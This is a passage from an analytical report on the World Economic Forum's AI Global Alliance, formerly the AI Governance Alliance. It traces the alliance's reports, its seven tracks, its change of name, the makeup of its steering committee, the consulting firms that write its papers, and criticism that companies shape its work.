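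To show that companies need help, the playbook cites a 2025 survey of 1,500 companies by Accenture and Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The survey placed 81% in the first two of four stages of maturity, meaning that they were improvising or had a strategy but had barely begun to apply it. Fewer than 1% were in the top stage. The Forum points out that the share in the third stage rose from 14% in 2024 to 19% in 2025, but its chart shows that the share in the lowest stage also rose, from 8% to 14%. The 2024 survey covered 1,000 companies, so a different mix of companies may explain some of either change.

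The playbook's distinction between commitments, claims and evidence is more useful. A company's promise to test its models is a commitment, its report that it has done so is a claim, and a certificate from an outside reviewer could be evidence. The Forum examines a voluntary code that the G7 countries agreed in 2023 and concludes that commitments to voluntary frameworks "alone are insufficient" to ensure transparent and accountable practice, a conclusion that applies equally to the alliance's own guidance.

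The Forum presents responsible AI to companies mainly as good business. Its *Research reveals 9 essential plays to govern AI responsibly* (2025) describes it as "the foundation of global competitiveness". This argument may persuade executives who would ignore a moral one, and it is sometimes true, since customers may leave a bank whose chatbot leaks their details. It helps least when a safeguard costs more than it earns. The playbook lists pressure for quick returns as a reason companies sacrifice safeguards, and in those cases a law would be more effective than a business argument. Yet the playbook also suggests that governments could avoid "unnecessary regulation" if enough companies manage their risks well.

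### Reports on adoption, energy and sovereignty

The World Economic Forum's timeline of the alliance lists fourteen reports or series from October 2024 to June 2026. The Forum lists them by date, but this report groups them by subject below.

| Subject | Number | Reports or series |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and responsible AI | 2 | *Governance in the Age of Generative AI* (October 2024); *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (September 2025) |
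| AI agents | 3 | *Navigating the AI Frontier* (December 2024); two reports titled *AI Agents in Action* (November 2025 and May 2026) |
| Adoption by business | 5 | *Industries in the Intelligent Age* (January 2025); *Proof over Promise* (January 2026); *Organizational Transformation in the Age of AI* (March 2026); *Asia's Human-led AI Opportunity* and *The AI-First Operating System* (June 2026) |
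| National competitiveness and sovereignty | 3 | *Blueprint for Intelligent Economies* (January 2025); *Rethinking AI Sovereignty* (January 2026); *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (May 2026) |
| Energy | 1 | *From Paradox to Progress* (December 2025) |

Some reports could go in two rows, because the agent reports help companies both adopt and control agents, and the playbook is partly about adoption. Even so, nine of the fourteen reports came out after September 2025, and none of those nine is mainly about regulation.

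The business reports are about reorganizing companies around AI. According to the summaries in the World Economic Forum's *Our Reports*, *The AI-First Operating System* draws on more than 50 leading organizations, and the Asian report reserves three responsibilities for people: setting direction, exercising judgement and holding accountability. The energy report covers making AI more efficient and using it to improve energy systems.

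The sovereignty reports advise countries on how much AI infrastructure to own and how much to share with trusted partners. One option is a "digital embassy", usually a data centre abroad that holds a country's data under that country's own laws. These reports continue the alliance's interest in countries that cannot build everything themselves, but they focus more on investing in AI, whereas in January 2024 the Forum wanted poorer countries to help govern it.

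The alliance also runs a recognition programme called MINDS, for "Meaningful, Intelligent, Novel, Deployable Solutions". The World Economic Forum's *Advancing AI Transformation* (2025) introduced it in January 2025 to find and spread AI solutions to "global challenges". *Proof over Promise* followed a year later and analyses hundreds of AI uses across more than 30 countries and 20 industries, according to Manila Bulletin's *WEF* (2026). An independent council of executives and experts looked for what the most promising cases had in common. These features included redesigned work, better data, modern technology and responsible governance, according to LatestLY's *WEF report finds how leading organisations are transitioning from AI experimentation*. Unsuccessful projects may have had the same features, which is hard to check through a programme that recognises successes.

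### Seven tracks and a new name

The three original tracks have become seven. The World Economic Forum's *AI Global Alliance* lists them as follows:

- AI Transformation of Industries: uses of AI in different sectors.
- Resilient AI Governance and Regulation: rules and institutions, with policy-makers and regulators.
- Frontier AI Systems and Capabilities: technical guardrails for advanced AI.
- AI Competitiveness through Regional Collaboration: wider access, infrastructure and better data.
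- AI-First Enterprises: companies that organize their work around AI.
- MINDS: recognition for successful uses.
- AI and Energy: the energy AI consumes and the energy it could save.

The first seems to continue the original track on applications, and the second and third continue those on governance and safety. None of the four additions is mainly about safety or regulation.

The alliance's name changed between September 2025, when the Forum credited the playbook to the "AI Governance Alliance", and 1 September 2026, when the World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026) used "AI Global Alliance". The Forum seems to have given no reason. Its timeline uses the new name for the June 2023 launch and does not show that the name once included "governance".

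The Forum has also changed how it describes the alliance's purpose. At the launch, the goal was to produce practical recommendations on responsible AI. The Forum now says the alliance "drives the global adoption of AI", and adds that this AI should serve society's needs and be open and accountable. The language in the Forum's annual reports has changed less. In 2025 the Forum described its technology work as supporting "astutely judged guardrails and regulation", along with the secure adoption of AI. A year later it described the challenge as accelerating innovation while sharing the benefits and managing the risks.

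Promoting AI may have displaced governing it in the alliance's work, which would fit the name, the new tracks and the reports since September 2025. Or the alliance may have stated its principles and then gone on to help people apply them. The World Economic Forum's *Initiatives* describes the governance track this way, as "bridging the gap" between principles and practice. Adoption was also part of the alliance's work from the beginning, and the 2026 playbook on agents contains more precise controls than anything in the Presidio Recommendations.

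The second reading fits the advice to companies, which has become more specific and easier to use, but the first better fits the advice to governments. The October 2024 report was the last on the timeline written mainly for regulators. The 2025 playbook still included a good deal for them, mostly about helping companies behave responsibly, and the later reports for governments concern investment and infrastructure. The alliance now publishes much more advice for governments on obtaining AI than on regulating it, though the governance track may be doing more in private meetings than its publications suggest.

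## Who belongs to the alliance, who writes its papers and how they were received

The alliance grew as its work moved towards adoption. In January 2024 it had more than 250 members from over 200 organizations on six continents, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Alliance Briefing Paper Series* (2024), which combines the alliance's first three papers. Members are individuals, so one organization can have several.

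The alliance's current size is uncertain because the Forum's website gave two different figures in November 2026. The alliance's home page gave more than 1,200 members from over 600 organizations, while *About the AI Global Alliance* gave 603 members from more than 500. The lower figure is probably out of date, since Digital Watch's profile *World Economic Forum*, which uses the alliance's old name, already gave a figure of over 600 members from more than 460 organizations. The Forum may have kept adding new reports to its "About" page without updating the count. If the higher figure is right, the alliance is almost five times as large as in January 2024, though the Forum does not explain who counts as a member.

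### What it costs to join

The Forum invites organizations to partner with the alliance but advertises no fee or entry requirements. It does charge companies to belong to the Forum itself. Lake (2026), in *Inside Davos’ pricey power club*, put the usual annual fee at $75,000 to $758,000, excluding badges for the Davos meeting. The Forum's *SME Membership* lists a package for smaller companies at 3,000 a year, presumably in dollars or Swiss francs.

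None of these prices is for the alliance itself. But the World Economic Forum's *Join us* describes taking part in projects and initiatives as a benefit of partnership, so a company that already pays the Forum can probably join the alliance without a separate fee. Ministries, universities and campaign groups probably don't pay corporate rates, since few of them could afford to.

According to the notes to the World Economic Forum's 2025–2026 accounts, internal groups check whether partners and members are suitable and eligible, but the Forum does not list the criteria there. The same notes include membership and partnership fees in its income, so the Forum depends partly on money from companies, including some that the alliance advises governments to regulate.

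### The steering committee

The steering committee advises on the alliance's direction and reviews its outputs. It began with ten members in August 2023, according to Emirates 24/7's *World Economic Forum selects Omar Al Olama for Steering Committee*. The World Economic Forum listed 17 members in its briefing series in January 2024 and 15 in *Our Partners* in November 2026.

| Date | Members | From companies | Ministers | Academics |
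|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| January 2024 | 17 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| November 2026 | 15 | 10 | 3 | 2 |

The first six company members were Brad Smith of Microsoft, Kent Walker of Google, Nick Clegg of Meta, Gary Cohn of IBM, Durga Malladi of the chip designer Qualcomm and Andrew Ng, then listed under his company Landing AI. The ministers were Paula Ingabire of Rwanda and Omar Al Olama of the United Arab Emirates. The academics were Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Lynne Parker of the University of Tennessee.

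By January 2024, seven people had joined the body that reviews the alliance's work. They included Singapore's minister for communications and information, Josephine Teo, and Sadie Creese, who teaches cybersecurity at Oxford. The other five came from companies: OpenAI, Inflection AI, Salesforce, the consulting firm Bain and the drug-discovery company Insitro. No one from OpenAI had been among the contributors to the Presidio Recommendations.

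By November 2026 Clegg, Parker, Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI and Daphne Koller of Insitro had left the list. Joel Kaplan had taken Meta's seat, and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, had joined, giving Google a second seat. The ten company members came from nine companies, all American. Anthropic had no seat, nor did any Chinese company or any official from the European Union, which passed the first comprehensive law on AI.

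Some of the job titles on this list are out of date. Singapore renamed Teo's ministry in July 2024, but the list still gives her old title. The page also gives two different titles for Cohn, and its quotations from supporters still refer to the "AI Governance Alliance". Al Olama was still the UAE's AI minister in December 2025, according to Aletihad's *Operation HOPE’s AI Ethics Council welcomes Omar Al Olama to board* (2025).

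No civil-society organization appears on any of the three lists, although the foreword to the 2024 series calls it "vital" to give "a seat at the table" to people usually left out of discussions of AI governance. The omission looks deliberate, because in 2024 the Forum described the committee as leaders from the public and private sectors and academia. The 2021 alliance had a broader steering committee. According to VentureBeat's *World Economic Forum launches global alliance to speed adoption of trustworthy AI*, it included Sharan Burrow, the head of the International Trade Union Confederation, as well as the OECD and UNESCO.

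The balance of seats on the committee is better evidence of who has access than of who has control. The Forum does not seem to publish the committee's minutes or votes, so outsiders cannot tell how often the committee changes a paper or whether some members rarely attend. In its latest annual report, the Forum loosely describes the committee's task as guiding work on competitiveness, governance and "real-world impact".

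The ministers have their own reasons to take part. Ingabire wants to keep Rwanda and its region from having to "play catch up" on AI governance. Al Olama told Emirates 24/7 that the alliance was a place both to solve problems and to showcase the UAE's successful practices.

### Who writes the papers

Consulting firms supply much of the labour. IBM Consulting helped lead the original tracks on safety and applications, and Accenture helped lead the one on governance. Both firms also provided "project fellows", employees who work on a paper alongside the Forum's staff. The *Presidio AI Framework* lists three Forum employees and seven fellows from IBM at the start of its acknowledgements, and *Generative AI Governance* lists three Forum employees and six fellows from Accenture. Neither paper identifies who drafted which passages. Executives from both firms and two from the Forum signed the foreword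 to the series.

The Forum gets skilled staff this way, but the firms also sell AI projects to the companies that read the advice. *Unlocking Value from Generative AI*, which IBM Consulting helped to write, is the clearest case. At least four of its six examples of successful AI involve companies with a role in the alliance. Brex and Synthesia, which makes video avatars, had executives in working groups, and Google had a seat on the steering committee. The fourth is IBM, which built a model with NASA to analyse satellite images. According to the paper, the model should make this analysis four times as fast with half the labelled data. The estimate may be sound, but IBM had an interest in including it.

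Most of the people credited in the papers were working group members who commented on drafts but did not write them. *Generative AI Governance* credits 85 members of the governance working group, of whom 37 worked for companies and 14 for governments or the European Parliament. The rest included Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a director at UNICEF and a director at Interpol. The officials included a senior aide to European Parliament member Dragoș Tudorache and civil servants from Germany, Italy, Estonia, Japan and Brazil. A researcher from the Chinese technology company Tencent and Kay Firth-Butterfield, the Forum's former director of AI, also took part.

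The safety group was closer to industry. The *Presidio AI Framework* credits 61 members, of whom 39 worked for companies and none for a government. Still, its membership was broader than the Forum's later description of the track as one for chief science officers and AI producers. It included Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the open letter calling for a pause, and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a non-profit that releases open models.

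A person credited in one of these papers took part in the work but may not endorse the result. Each paper has a disclaimer that its opinions do not necessarily reflect the views of the people or organizations listed. Some of those credited also disagree with each other in public. Hendrycks's organization published a well-known statement in 2023 that treats AI as a possible cause of human extinction. *Generative AI Governance* cites the statement only as one position in its debate on existential risk. The Forum does not seem to publish the comments on its drafts, so it is unclear whether Hendrycks asked for something stronger or was content to see the position represented.

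Membership can still serve as a credential. In *Prof. Gasser is part of the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance*, the Technical University of Munich announced that Urs Gasser, one of its deans, was a member and directed readers to the alliance's papers.

### Press, scholars and governments

Much of the press coverage of the January 2024 papers repeated the press release from the World Economic Forum (2024) and offered no independent opinion of the papers. Pharmaceutical Technology's *Davos AI Governance Alliance calls for stronger global collaboration* summarized the Forum's call for cooperation and quoted Cathy Li. The same text appeared on Just Style, which covers the clothing trade, and on Railway Technology, Ship Technology and Clinical Trials Arena. Burger (2024) restated the Forum's appeal for better data and more computing power in *Global AI Governance Alliance calls for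 inclusive access to AI data*, written for a South African engineering magazine.

The scholarly response is also thin. *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025), a survey of the field, has a short passage on the alliance under the heading "The World Economic Forum's AI Governance Framework". It describes the alliance's tracks in words close to those on the Forum's website, but does not examine the *Presidio AI Framework* or discuss whether any company has used it. This mention shows only that researchers know the alliance exists, though other scholars may have studied its papers more closely.

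It is unclear whether any law, national strategy or OECD document draws on the alliance's papers. A citation would not prove influence, because officials often cite reports that support what they had already decided. Better evidence would be a draft law that changed after the alliance gave advice, or an official who said a particular paper led to a decision. The alliance could also have influence without being cited, for example if a civil servant used an idea from a working group.

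Rwanda and Singapore both have ministers on the steering committee, but this does not show that the alliance shaped their AI policies. Rwanda's national AI policy dates from 2022, before the alliance existed. Singapore published a governance framework for generative AI in May 2024, four months after the alliance's first papers, so some influence is possible. But Singapore had already worked on AI governance for years and may have influenced the alliance more than the reverse. *Generative AI Governance* uses both countries as examples of national AI policy.

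The links to the United Nations are similar. The UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, a list of the experts on the panel, describes Al Olama as a member of the Forum's "AI Governance Council", which probably means the steering committee. He could have carried ideas between the two bodies, but his membership of both does not show that he did.

The Forum has more reason than anyone to publicize any successes, but it gives few details. Under the heading "How we are driving impact" on the alliance's home page, it mentions bringing people together, producing reports and leading "forward-thinking regulatory practices", but doesn't name any country that changed a rule as a result.

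### Company influence and the Forum's defence

Published criticism that names the alliance is hard to find. Critics have more often objected to the wider model, in which companies join governments and campaigners in discussing how to govern technology. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, called in 2020 for a global alliance to take power back from large technology companies and defend democracy. VentureBeat compared her proposal with the Forum's 2021 alliance, which included the companies as partners. Vilas Dhar, whose foundation funded that alliance, preferred "shared decision making" to "corralling the behavior of tech companies". He thought that including the elite and the marginalized in the same discussions would change the balance of power between them.

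Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* argues that governments' international AI summits, including the one India hosted in 2026, gave civil-society groups and researchers from poorer countries more ways to take part but not much influence over decisions. The objection fits the alliance at least as well, because campaigners can comment on its drafts but have no seat on the committee that reviews them.

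Paying companies have other ways to be heard, which give them much more opportunity to press their case than a civil-society group that comments on a paper for free. According to Lake, higher-paying participants at Davos can get places on panels and invitations to closed-door discussions with government officials. The World Economic Forum's *Strategic Partner Associate* describes one group of partner companies as helping to "shape the agenda" and promises them "privileged access" to its networks and experts.

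The Forum mainly defends the alliance with the argument Jurgens made for creating it, that governments cannot manage AI without companies. The Forum's *Responsible AI governance can be achieved through multistakeholder collaboration* makes the same case. At the launch, the Forum described the alliance as combining companies' knowledge, governments' authority and civil society's objectives. In the Forum's annual report in September 2026, its president, Alois Zwinggi, wrote more broadly that the world often lacks trust and sustained dialogue more than it lacks expertise or solutions.

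The point about knowledge is strong. OpenAI and Google know things about their models that no ministry can easily discover, and rules written without that knowledge could be unworkable. But a regulator can question companies, or order them to disclose information, without letting them review its conclusions. The need for their knowledge is a better reason to give companies places in the working groups than to give them two-thirds of the steering committee.

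*Generative AI Governance* acknowledges the criticism that technical standards can shift regulatory power from governments to private bodies, but adds that standards are increasingly important for trade and investment. It also raises regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. It advises supervisors who test new systems with companies to give those companies the confidence to take part while "addressing the fear of regulatory capture". It does not suggest how, and it does not apply either concern to the alliance.

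According to the paper, global rules need the perspectives of governments, civil society, academia, industry and the communities that AI affects to be legitimate. The alliance itself does not meet this standard. Its governance working group came reasonably close, but its steering committee has no one to represent civil society or those communities.

There is no direct evidence that companies weakened the alliance's advice. Its neutrality on open models would suit a committee that included both Meta, which favoured open release, and OpenAI, which kept its leading models closed, but it could equally reflect disagreement among the experts. The lack of thresholds in the *Presidio AI Framework* could equally have had nothing to do with company influence, since in January 2024 there was no agreed way to set them.

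A body made up of states can draw on the authority of governments but may find it harder to get companies to share what they know. One example is the World AI Cooperation Organization, a treaty-based body from July 2026 that *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) identifies as a Chinese initiative. The Forum could keep its access to companies and still answer much of the criticism by adding civil-society seats to the steering committee and publishing the comments on each draft, as many regulators do when they consult the public.
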